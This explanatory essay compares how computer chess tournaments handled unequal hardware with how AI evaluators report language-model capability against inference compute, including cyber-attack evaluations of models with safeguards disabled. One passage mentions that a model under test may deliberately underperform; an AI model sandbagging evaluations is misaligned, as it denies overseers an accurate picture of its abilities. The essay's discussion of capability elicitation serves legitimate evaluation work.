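# How game AI competitions dealt with unequal hardware, and what this implies for reporting AI capability against compute

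## Why a score depends on the machine and the budget

Chess programs have met in public tournaments since 1970. A program plays better on a faster computer, so a tournament result reflects the machines as well as the software. Organisers have had to decide which to rank. Evaluators of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, now face a similar decision, because a model's score on a hard task often rises with the computation they let it use.

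Entrants' hardware can differ greatly when a competition sets no limit on it, as at the 2022 World Computer Chess Championship. *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships*, the organisers' report, lists one entrant running on eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors, another on 64 ARM processors, and a third on a water-cooled 128-core server that also had a graphics processor.

### How an engine turns time into strength

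Programmers call a game-playing program an engine, as distinct from the machine it runs on. An engine chooses its move by search. It generates the legal moves from the current position, then the replies to each, then the answers to those replies, building a tree. Each position in the tree is a node, and each move by one side is a ply, a word that *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) traces to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on machine learning. At some depth the engine stops and gives every final position a number for how good it looks, which in older programs was mostly a count of the pieces. It then works back up the tree by a procedure called minimax, which assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself.

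The game tree grows exponentially with depth. If every position offers W moves, there are W^D positions D plies down. In chess, W averages about 35, which gives about 1.5 million positions at four plies and 1.8 billion at six. At a million positions per second, a program would take half an hour to search the six-ply layer and about 18 hours to search the seven-ply layer.

Programmers have found ways to avoid most of this work. The oldest is alpha-beta pruning. Once the engine has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it drops that move without looking at the other replies. If the engine happens to try the best move first everywhere, the number of final positions falls from W^D to

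W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. Six plies then cost about 86,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion. Growth is still exponential, though. Each further ply multiplies the work by about six on average (the square root of 35), so under ideal pruning a machine six times faster buys roughly one more ply.

Current engines take risks to prune far more than this. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, discards over 90% of moves and can overlook a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found, according to its developers. "Depth" therefore no longer means a complete look-ahead. In one test from the starting position, published in Stockfish's *Useful data*, version 10 examined 135 million nodes to reach a nominal depth of 30, while version 17 examined 6.3 million.

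One reason deeper search helps is the horizon effect. An engine with a fixed search limit may play pointless delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss just past the limit, where the evaluation no longer registers it. Marsland gives a position in which even an eight-ply search might sacrifice four pawns and still count a doomed queen as saved. A deeper search exposes the loss. Depth can also make up for crude evaluation. At the 1980 world championship, Belle, an engine with purpose-built hardware, beat the more selective program Chaos in a playoff. Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than compensates for missing chess knowledge. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's two builders, later measured the link between search and strength directly, in experiments he published in 1982.

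In a tournament, the clock limits how long an engine can search. A time control of 10+0.1 gives each side 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. Serious contests allow much more. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) describes time controls ranging from 30 minutes plus 10 seconds per move in the lower divisions to 120 minutes plus 15 seconds per move in the final. To fit the clock, an engine searches one ply deep, then two, then three, and plays the best move it has found when it decides to stop. A machine twice as fast completes in one minute a search that would otherwise take two, so speed and time are close to interchangeable.

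The usual measure of an engine's speed is nodes per second. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* notes that the same version plays better with more nodes per second, but that the figure can't be used to rank different versions. When the developers replaced their handwritten evaluation with a neural network, the engine typically examined about half as many positions per second but played much better chess.

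### The Elo scale

Chess players and chess engines both use Elo ratings, which turn results into differences in strength. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where E is the share of the available points, with a win worth one and a draw a half. Equal players expect 0.5. A player 400 points ahead expects about 0.91.

The formula also gives the rating difference for a known score. If an engine takes 4 points from 20 games, then E = 0.2, so 10^(−d/400) = 4 and d = −400 × log₁₀ 4, a deficit of about 241 points. Twenty games are too few for a precise estimate, however. If none was a draw, scores one standard error either side of 0.2 correspond to deficits of about 156 and 362 points.

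In a larger match, Stockfish's developers played their engine against itself for 1,000 games, giving one side eight times as much time. That side won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a score of 0.778, which the formula converts to an advantage of 218 points. Both sides ran the same program, but anyone who saw only the crosstable would conclude that one side's program was far better.

Elo differences also depend on conditions unrelated to speed, such as the choice of openings. Top engines draw most of their games from balanced positions, so testers often start them from ones that favor one side. At 60+0.6, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points with one set of openings and by 72 with another. Ratings from different lists are even harder to compare, because each list has its own pool of opponents and its own anchor, the player whose rating fixes all the others.

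### How a language-model agent spends its budget

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent is a model running in a loop. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a command line, reads the result, and continues. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools, and keeps track of earlier steps. Each pass uses inference compute, also called test-time compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it.

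A larger compute budget can be used in different ways. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates tokens that carry out the steps of a task from tokens used for reasoning, planning and checking. An evaluator can also use the same total for one long attempt, which gives the agent room to notice a mistake and recover, or for several shorter attempts, any one of which may succeed.

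Most evaluations cap the total number of tokens at a token budget, but they differ in which tokens they count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning. For each attempt, it records the token count at which the credited answer first appeared. If a correct answer arrives after four million tokens, a cap of one million would have turned that attempt into a failure, scored the same as an attempt in which the model made no progress.

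Such a cap affects some tasks more than others. In the cybersecurity and software tasks that AISI examined, the tokens an agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. The longest tasks are therefore the first to hit the limit. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model AISI tested got all the way through on a budget below 30 million tokens. The cap matters little for some other tasks, such as HealthBench, a set of medical conversations on which every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

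A token budget resembles a chess clock, except that a faster machine gets more thinking done under a clock and only finishes sooner under a token budget. The closer counterpart in chess is a match with a fixed number of nodes per side, which Stockfish's developers play when they want to exclude the computer's speed from the comparison. Equal token budgets also don't mean equal computation, since a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one. METR (2026), an evaluation group, therefore treats a score as a function of the resources used, which can be measured in tokens, time or money. It argues that the figure should ideally include all resources, including those used by any experiments the agent runs.

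METR also points out that an agent may plan differently for a large budget than for a small one, just as a worker with a week plans differently from one with a day. An agent's score after the first million tokens of a long run may therefore differ from its score in a run where it was told at the start that it had only a million. It is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

### What goes into a score

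Any of these results depends on the program or model, the compute, the scaffold, and the skill of whoever set the system up. Each can partly substitute for the others, which makes their effects hard to separate afterwards. Stockfish 17 at 10+0.1 played almost level with Stockfish 14 at 60+0.6, finishing 7 points ahead with one set of openings and 5 behind with another. About three years of programming had improved play about as much as six times the thinking time, at least at that fast pace.

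Engines also have something like a scaffold, consisting of an opening book of prepared moves and endgame tablebases, which store the correct result of every position with few enough pieces. The tablebases add little to a current engine (2.7 Elo for Stockfish 15 in one fast test), but a language model's scaffold can matter much more. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and gave credit if any answer was right. The repeated tries added 9.3 percentage points without feedback on correctness, and 25.2 when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. A user with an open question could not supply that feedback, so the larger gain reflects the test protocol more than what a user would get.

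The skill of the people involved is the least visible of the four. Stockfish loses about 97 Elo points if a user sets it to display its two best moves instead of one, because it spends part of its search on the second move. It loses almost 50 points, in the worst case tested at a time control of 60+0.6, if it has too little memory to store positions it has already analysed. On some recent PCs, the operating system may run the engine on the slower of two kinds of processor core without warning. These are all set-up mistakes, and the program itself is unchanged. The corresponding work with language models is called elicitation, which means getting a model to show the ability it has through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their elicitation simple and general, and they present their results as a lower bound on the ability such methods can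 draw out.

### Who runs the contests and the evaluations

The World Computer Chess Championship, first held in 1974, let entrants use any hardware, except in 2009, when it limited them to eight cores. From 2010, a separate software championship ran all entrants on identical machines. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which ran the World Computer Chess Championship, was for decades the main organiser in computer chess. According to *CHESS*, a talk by its president, Schaeffer, it was founded in 1977 as the International Computer Chess Association and renamed in 2002. The ICGA announced the championship's last edition, in Santiago de Compostela, in *2024 world computer chess championships* (2024).

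In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online contest run by the chess site Chessdom, entrants submit software and the organisers supply the hardware. Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) describes two machines, one with 256 processor cores for conventional engines and one with eight graphics cards for engines built on large neural networks. Stockfish won Season 29, its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

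Three organisations matter most here for language models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models, often on cyber attacks. METR is best known for its time horizon metric, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In 2026 it also examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes the third test in the series as placing a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions or a stated goal.

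### Four views on unequal compute

Organisers and evaluators have taken four broad positions on what to do about all this.

- **Open hardware:** let everyone bring the most powerful system they can field, and rank the systems as they stand.
- **One machine or one budget:** give every entrant the same computer or the same allowance of time, tokens or money, so that differences in the result come from the software.
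- **Conversion:** let the machines differ, but adjust thinking time or scores by a common unit, such as speed relative to a named reference computer.
- **A curve:** measure each system at many levels of spending and report how its score changes, instead of choosing one level for everybody.

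## The case for open hardware: measure the strongest system anyone can field

The World Computer Chess Championship allowed open hardware for almost all of its history. Schaeffer (2023) wrote in introducing the 2023 event that programs could use any hardware they could "beg, borrow, and (hopefully not) steal". The four entrants' hardware ranged from a machine with 24 processor cores to a cluster with 3,200.

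Engine authors made many of the arguments for open hardware in 2009, when the ICGA introduced an eight-core cap that it later reversed. Robert Hyatt, lead author of the two-time champion Cray Blitz, and Vincent Diepeveen, author of the engine Diep, defended unlimited hardware in *WCCC 2009*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, where they posted as bob and diep.

### What a world title means

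Hyatt compared the championship to heavyweight boxing. Boxers in the lighter classes may have better technique, but the heavyweight class has no upper weight limit because it is for the strongest. He argued that a chess title without a qualifier should likewise go to the strongest computer player that exists. Another poster in the thread, BubbaTough, thought organisers who wanted to restrict hardware should hold a microcomputer championship and call it that. He noted that the cap would have excluded Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and the one champion chess computer the general public knew.

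Others disagreed about whether the hardware was part of the competitor. In a second thread, *WCCC 2009 - Limit of 8 cores*, a poster called playjunior pointed out that Formula 1 is also about the best, yet has many technical rules to stop rich teams from outspending the others. He compared the hardware to the car and the program to the driver. Hyatt replied that Formula 1 is about a human driver and computer chess has none. He concluded that a computer chess contest is all about the car, which includes the hardware and the software. Playjunior ended by calling the question a matter of taste.

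The two kinds of event give different information, though. People who wanted to compare programs on equal machines could already consult rating lists such as CCRL and SSDF. One programmer, CThinker, saw no point in travelling halfway around the globe to find out what the lists had already established. An open championship could measure how good computer chess had become with the best machines available, which the lists did not. But each entrant played only about ten games, so the championship's rankings were much less precise than those of the lists.

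### Parallel search as part of the skill

Making good use of extra processors in a chess engine takes skill, because alpha-beta pruning depends on results the engine already has. When many processors search different moves at once, some search moves that a single processor would have skipped because of an earlier result. The processors also spend time exchanging information. Hyatt's program ran about six times as fast on eight cores as on one, and a weaker parallel search would gain less from the same machine.

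Diepeveen gave a hypothetical example in which one engine reaches 3300 Elo on four cores and hardly improves on 16, while another reaches 4000 on 16. A contest limited to a few cores would not show the second engine's full strength, and it gives programmers little reason to write such an engine. Playjunior replied that eight cores were enough to reward good parallel search, citing the engine Zappa, which had gained on its rivals as the number of cores rose from one to eight. That answer is reasonable for desktop machines, but it leaves out programs written for hundreds of processors or for unusual hardware.

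Such programs can also do badly on a common machine for reasons unrelated to their quality. Hyatt recalled an annual event at which the organiser, Don Beal, ran every program on computers he supplied. Cray Blitz relied on the vector hardware of a Cray supercomputer and would have run far more slowly on a PC. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, could not have taken part because it used special-purpose chips. According to Hyatt, the event ended for lack of interest.

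A similar mismatch occurred in 2023, when the ICGA ran its software championship on a common machine with eight cores and a weak graphics card. Every engine had the same hardware, but this put Stoofvlees, which benefits from fast graphics processors, at a disadvantage. Fritz won. Stoofvlees won the open championship, where it ran on four fast graphics cards, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

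### Whether special machines drove progress

Hyatt also argued that unusual machines had kept the field alive. He credited Belle, HiTech, Deep Thought and Deep Blue, among others, with creating public interest in computer chess, and asked where the field would be without them. The winners in ICGA's *World Computer Chess Championship* support part of this. Special-purpose machines and supercomputers won every title in the 1980s: Belle in 1980, Cray Blitz in 1983 and 1986, and Deep Thought in 1989. Ed Schröder's Rebel ended this streak in 1992 while running on a microcomputer.

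It is harder to show that the open rule caused the progress. IBM had a strong reason to build Deep Blue anyway, because it wanted to beat the human world champion. Engines have also improved quickly without open hardware, as Stockfish did while repeatedly winning titles on TCEC's own machines. Open events may have mattered most when the field was small and few people could see a strong program play.

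### Money, access and cheating

Critics of the open rule worried that the richest entrant would win. Hyatt replied that people borrow these machines rather than buy them. He had started working with Cray by contacting the company, and he said that Diepeveen and Anthony Cozzie, who wrote Zappa, had obtained large machines in similar ways. Public computing centres also accept applications. Playjunior doubted that a manufacturer would lend an unknown amateur a $500,000 server, and Hyatt conceded that it helps to have a fairly strong engine first. Entrants with neither a good program nor an institution behind them would therefore still be at a disadvantage.

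Equal hardware would remove only the most visible inequality between competitors. CThinker could not work on his program for 16 hours a day, run millions of test games on a cluster, or have a master-level player tune his code and prepare his openings. He put his overall disadvantage against commercial developers at 100 to 1.

Diepeveen added that limiting cores does not limit spending. An eight-core Intel machine at 3.6 GHz had a combined clock rate of 28.8 GHz. A 12-core AMD machine at 2.4 GHz had the same total, but only the Intel machine was legal under the cap. He estimated that a 16-core AMD computer built from second-hand processors would reach 35.2 GHz and cost about $2,500. It was also illegal, although complete Intel systems of the kind that competed cost about €10,000. His point about price doesn't depend on combined clock rates, which are a crude measure of chess speed because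 processors do different amounts of work per cycle and engines lose some efficiency with each extra core.

He also thought open hardware made cheating less rewarding. An entrant playing remotely in a capped event could secretly consult a much larger computer. That advantage shrinks if the official entry already uses the largest machine its author can find. But this helps only when the honest entrants have large machines too.

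### Did the biggest machine win?

The championship's history offers a few tests of the charge that entrants could buy the title with hardware. Diepeveen recalled that in 1999 Fritz played on a Siemens computer that weighed about 500 kilograms and arrived by truck, and that three supercomputers also entered. The winner was Shredder, which he did not describe as having an exceptional machine.

The contrast was greater in 2006, when the reigning champion, Zappa, competed in Turin. Cozzie wrote in his *WCCC 2006 Report* that he had obtained time on a 1,024-processor supercomputer, of which Zappa could use 512 processors at once. Shay Bushinsky, in *how Deep Junior conquered Turin*, gave Zappa's peak speed as 100 million nodes per second, against 9.3 million for his own engine, Junior. Node counts from different engines are not directly comparable, but Cozzie also reported that Zappa was searching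 three or four plies deeper than the year before. According to a forum discussion that included jhoro (2006), the tournament's hardware table listed four cores for Junior and eight each for Shredder and Rybka.

Junior won the title with seven wins and four draws, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli computer world chess champion*. Shredder and Rybka finished half a point behind, according to ChessBase's *Junior wins Computer Chess World Championship* (2006), and Zappa came fourth, 1.5 points behind the winner. The largest machine didn't guarantee the title, but the result is weak evidence that Junior was the stronger system. If the games were independent, Junior's score of 9 out of 11 has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If Zappa's score was about as uncertain, the gap between them was about 1.3 standard errors, which luck could easily produce.

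Supporters of both positions can cite the 2008 championship in Beijing. HIARCS's *16th World Computer Chess Championship* gives the machines and scores:

| Program | Machine | Score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka (later disqualified) | cluster, 40 cores | 8 |
| HIARCS | 8 cores at 4 GHz | 7 |
| Junior | 12 cores at 2.67 GHz | 6 |
| Cluster Toga | cluster, 24 cores | 5.5 |
| Shredder | 8 cores at 3.16 GHz | 4.5 |
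| Falcon | 2 cores at 2.1 GHz | 4 |
| Jonny | cluster, 16 cores | 4 |
| Sjeng | 4 cores at 2.8 GHz | 3.5 |
| The Baron | 4 cores at 2 GHz | 2.5 |
| Mobile Chess | Nokia 6120c phone | 0 |

HIARCS, on eight cores, finished ahead of Cluster Toga on 24, and Falcon on two cores tied with Jonny on 16. HIARCS is now the official champion, but only because the ICGA later disqualified Rybka after finding that its author, Vasik Rajlich, had plagiarised two other programs. Rybka ran on the largest machine and won the tournament at the board. It also beat HIARCS in their individual game, according to Clavius in *Rybka Wins World Computer Chess Championship*.

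Entrants with more cores generally did better. Leaving out the phone, the rank correlation between number of cores and score in this table is about 0.68. The cores may not explain all of the difference, since strong teams may also find it easier to borrow large machines. Rybka was probably the best engine on ordinary computers as well. Playjunior, who did not support unlimited hardware, ranked Zappa on four cores second only to Rybka.

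The 2023 result is closer to that of 2006. Jonny, running on 3,200 cores, finished behind Stoofvlees, which ran on one computer with 64 cores and four graphics cards. Overall, the biggest machine did not always win. Nobody can tell from the record how much of a particular win came from the hardware, which is the main drawback of the open rule.

### What a well-funded attacker could obtain

That drawback matters less in many safety evaluations. A government assessing whether a language model could help someone break into a power company needs to know what an attacker could achieve with the model, regardless of whether the ability comes from the model's training, a large compute budget or a clever scaffold. The relevant system is the strongest one that somebody would realistically build, which is similar to Hyatt's argument about the world title.

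One success is enough to show that a model can do something at the compute budget used, while a failure shows only that it didn't succeed at that budget with that setup. A low budget can therefore make a dangerous model look safe, which is much more likely than a high budget making a harmless one look dangerous.

Noam Brown argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that developers should update their preparedness frameworks, the policies that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, to account for realistic high-compute use. Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on poker programs and reasoning models, argued in June 2026 that a state could spend over $10 million on one task. Evaluators with a few hundred dollars have to project from cheaper runs to estimate what such an attacker could do.

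A lower limit can still be useful for comparing models released at different times, which is easier when the limit stays fixed. AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. But 2.5 million tokens is a twelfth of the smallest budget on which any model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, so the estimate isn't a ceiling on what an attacker could do.

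### AISI's Zero Energy test

AISI's hardest simulated network to date, Zero Energy, gives an idea of how much such an attack might cost. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised it without human help in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it.

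GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under these conditions is above about 78%.

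Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this amounted to a foothold inside the network. Other conditions could have made the task easier or harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access.

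AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. That caution is appropriate when a model fails on a limited budget, but success would be equally hard to rule out for almost any model.

Almost any criminal group could afford the $168 in compute for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the more important restriction was access to a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity work and gave approved security users access to a more permissive version.

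A state-sized budget matters more for targets on which the model usually fails. Suppose that an attempt on such a target also costs $168 and succeeds once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who made 12 attempts would see no success 99.9% of the time. With $10 million, an attacker could make about 60,000 attempts, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^60,000 ≈ 99.8%

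Real attempts are not independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill may fail every time for the same reason, and the defenders of a live network would probably notice thousands of failed intrusions. The calculation is more realistic for work an attacker can do privately, such as looking for flaws in a copy of the target's software.

### What companies and the EU require

OpenAI's definition of "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, sets no limit on cost. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets. AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, especially under the second criterion.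 A model that needed $10 million to do the same would still meet the definition, but a company would find this out only by testing with a large enough budget.

The main developers have made similar commitments about elicitation. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to approximating everything that the relevant adversary could extract from a model, by using its highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to testing models without safety training that might hide their abilities, and to considering the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. Google DeepMind made a looser commitment in its February 2025 framework, saying it would try to give models appropriate scaffolding and other additions.

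The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about inference compute. Companies that sign it agree to elicit a model's capabilities as well as misuse actors realistically could, and the code lists test-time compute among the things evaluators can adjust. Signatories also agree to give evaluation teams enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. None of these documents sets an amount in tokens or dollars, so two companies could follow the same rule and test with very different budgets.

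Evaluators' incentives also differ from those in chess, and an open budget is only useful if whoever controls it is trying to find the model's limits. Zappa's author had every reason to get the most out of his supercomputer, but a developer testing its own model for dangerous abilities may prefer not to find them, because a positive result can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. The model may also underperform on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on that model, covers elicitation in one section and deliberate underperformance in another.

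### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Companies also have to decide whether a model needs a new safety report when they sell it with a larger inference budget. Google's Deep Think mode considers many ideas in parallel before answering. When Google introduced it for Gemini 3 in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, it said it would give safety testers access before subscribers. The extra compute raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro to 45.1% for the preview of Deep Think, at about 100 times the cost.

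Google later released an upgraded version, which scored 84.6% on the same test according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google did not publish a separate model card, the document in which developers describe a system and its safety tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed it and called the omission "nuts" given the jump in capability. Google said that the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had done additional safety testing and would share the results.

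Critics had some reason to expect a model card, because the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had one, which the programmer Simon Willison linked to when it came out. Critics had also told Fortune (2025) that Google broke its public commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report.

Brown's argument about high-compute use makes the dispute partly about how much compute the tests used. If Google had already tested Gemini 3 Pro with as much inference compute as a determined user could apply, a higher-compute mode would add little risk, and a second report might add little information. But if the earlier tests had used an ordinary amount, they could not show what the model would do with a hundred times as much. A user with programmatic access could also run the ordinary model many times and combine the answers, without waiting for the company to sell this as a product. On this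 view, a company should run the high-compute test when it first releases the model. It would still have to explain any upgrade that went beyond extra compute.

### Inference compute and training thresholds

Governments have often used training compute to decide which models to scrutinize. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Such thresholds work best if a model's abilities depend mainly on its training. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference scaling could undermine them, because a developer could keep training compute below the limit and compensate by using more compute when running the model.

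Fernando Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this argument on public benchmark results. He grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla says that 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, a factor of 25, can replace one order of magnitude of training, but his token counts imply a factor of about 14, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within earlier researchers' estimates of one to two orders of magnitude.

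At those rates, evading a threshold by a wide margin would be very expensive. Making a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27 would take about 3,000 to 16,000 times as much inference compute, if the trade-off held that far. It probably wouldn't, because performance in his data stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens. A smaller gap is more plausible. On some benchmarks, models trained to reason at length performed like models with ten times their training compute, so a threshold could easily be off by a factor of ten.

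These estimates are limited because most developers don't disclose training compute and the benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics. The analysis also doesn't cover making repeated attempts and selecting the best result, which is the method an attacker who can recognise a successful attempt would use. The results therefore suggest that training thresholds remain useful for finding models to test, but not that they bound what a large inference budget can achieve.

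Ord's second argument is harder to answer with this kind of data. A developer can use inference compute to produce high-quality examples, train a better model of similar size on them, and repeat. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that this could leave policymakers with less insight into the most capable models. The relevant compute budget might then be the one a company uses internally, before any outside evaluator sees the system.

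### What a ceiling tells ordinary users

Most people will never spend $10 million on a task or play chess on a supercomputer. Harvey Williamson, who operated HIARCS at the 2008 championship, complained that people had bought Zappa after it won the world title on fast hardware, then found it mediocre on their own computers. Others in the discussion asked him to name these buyers, and Hyatt doubted that more than 500 people had bought the program. Even if few people were misled, the open result has a real limit, because a customer choosing a program needs to know how it performs on an ordinary machine, just as a company choosing a model needs to know how it performs at a price the company can pay.

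Hyatt thought buyers shouldn't expect this from a championship, just as they shouldn't expect a Ford from a dealer to match one in a NASCAR race. His argument is reasonable if someone else publishes results for ordinary machines, as the chess rating lists did, but it is weaker when a developer advertises only its most expensive result.

A result that only the most expensive systems can achieve today can soon become affordable to ordinary users. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of language-model benchmarks, was falling by a factor of about 73 per year. At that rate, a result that cost $10 million would cost about $1,900 two years later. A different average of his estimates, which leaves out one outlying score level, gives a factor of 27 and a cost of about $13,700. Both rates come from much cheaper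 tasks, so they may not apply to one that costs $10 million today.

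## The case for one machine or one budget for everyone

Rybka won the 2008 World Computer Chess Championship in Beijing on 40 cores. That December, ICGA president David Levy announced that entrants in the 2009 championship could use no more than eight. In *Times They Are A Changing*, Levy saw no point in an event that could be won by sheer processing power when nearly all the programs ran on a handful of processors. If the ICGA allowed 20, 40 or 80 cores, he argued, most programmers would have to obtain an expensive machine to show their program at its best, and "one should not be able to buy the title in this way."

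He chose eight cores because shops sold such machines, and promised to review the number every year as the retail market changed. Owners of larger machines could still enter an open chess event at the Computer Olympiad, the ICGA's annual contest in many games, but it carried no world title.

Levy left hardware open in Go and other games where the best programs had not yet reached the level of human world champions. In those games, one of the ICGA's aims was the fastest possible progress towards that level, which was a reason to allow any machine. Chess programs had already passed that level, and the main aim in chess was now to discover which program was best. On this view, the right hardware rule depends on the organiser's aim.

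The rating lists, though, already had far more games than any tournament from which to identify the best chess program. In bob and diep's thread, Dann Corbit put three of them at about 120,000, 155,000 and 297,000 games, which were often sufficient to estimate a program's strength to within 20 Elo points. If 40% of games end in draws, a program's score over nine games against equal opponents has a standard error of about 90 Elo points, compared with about 9 over a thousand games. Equal machines remove hardware differences as a source of error in a tournament result, but they do not reduce the error from playing so few games.

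Mark Uniacke, who wrote HIARCS, had a different reason for defending the cap. In a statement that CThinker quoted in *ICGA Forum*, he worried that the contest would run out of contestants. HIARCS had used faster hardware than many entrants in its last two tournaments, but some rivals had about five times as much. Chess software sales brought in too little to pay for a "hardware arms race", and he thought other programmers had already stopped entering for this reason. He was willing to give up his own advantage over smaller entrants for closer competition.

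Uniacke's main example was a tournament in Paderborn that the organisers had cancelled for lack of entries. Diepeveen blamed the short notice and the date, which fell between Christmas and New Year. In the thread *Maybe you should try single-core next year*, Hyatt said he thought the world championship was losing entrants because of the money and time it took to attend.

### What counts as eight cores

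The limit was hard to define. The ICGA's *Rules for the 17th World Computer-Chess Championship* (2009) called it "somewhat experimental" and allowed eight "logical cores" on one motherboard with at most four sockets. A larger machine could enter if its operator restricted it to eight. Levy published this wording on April 10, a month before the first round, in *Clarification of the 8-cores rule for the WCCC (updated)*.

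A logical core is a core as the operating system counts it. Some Intel processors have hyper-threading, which lets one physical core handle two streams of instructions and appear as two logical cores. In a TalkChess thread about the clarification, Hyatt noted that a four-core chip with hyper-threading would count as eight logical cores, although a chess programmer would switch the feature off and run on four. He asked whether he could use two such chips, which had eight physical cores but could show 16 logical ones.

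The ICGA then loosened the rule to permit hyper-threading and small clusters with eight cores in total. Lukas Cimiotti, who built Rybka's hardware, apparently did not hear about the change in time. According to the team's account in Chess Daily News' *Report from the 17th World Computer Chess Championship*, he bought an expensive Intel Xeon W5580 system, although he would have preferred to connect two four-core computers.

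Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, thought this showed the flaw in the rule. He argued that loose limits encourage innovation and strict ones make a contest cheaper to enter, but that the eight-core limit did neither, because it ruled out clusters of ordinary components and favoured costly workstations.

A limit was also hard to apply to unusual hardware. In *A compromise idea for the WCCC hardware limit*, Thomas Mayer asked how many cores a graphics card has, and how the rule would treat Hydra, a chess machine with special-purpose chips. He wanted no limit at all, but thought that an organiser who imposed one should also supply the computers. Supplying them would settle what counts as a core, but it would also exclude clever hardware, which was why he opposed it.

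### The 2009 results

At the championship in Pamplona in May 2009, the machines were still far from equal, as the table in ICGA's *17th World Computer Chess Championship* shows. Rybka, Junior, Shredder and HIARCS each had eight W5580 cores at 3.2 GHz. Deep Sjeng played seven rounds on four cores and the last two on eight. These five programs took the first five places. The Baron had four cores at 2.0 GHz, so its combined clock rate was less than a third of that of any of the first four programs, and its processor design was older.

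Rybka won with 8 points out of 9, a point and a half ahead of Junior, Shredder and Deep Sjeng. It also won all five of its games in the open Olympiad event, where it ran on a 52-core cluster, according to ChessBase's *Rybka wins 17th World Computer Chess Championship* (2009). The cap did not change the winner at the board, but the ICGA later disqualified Rybka from the 2009 championship too, which left the three runners-up as joint champions.

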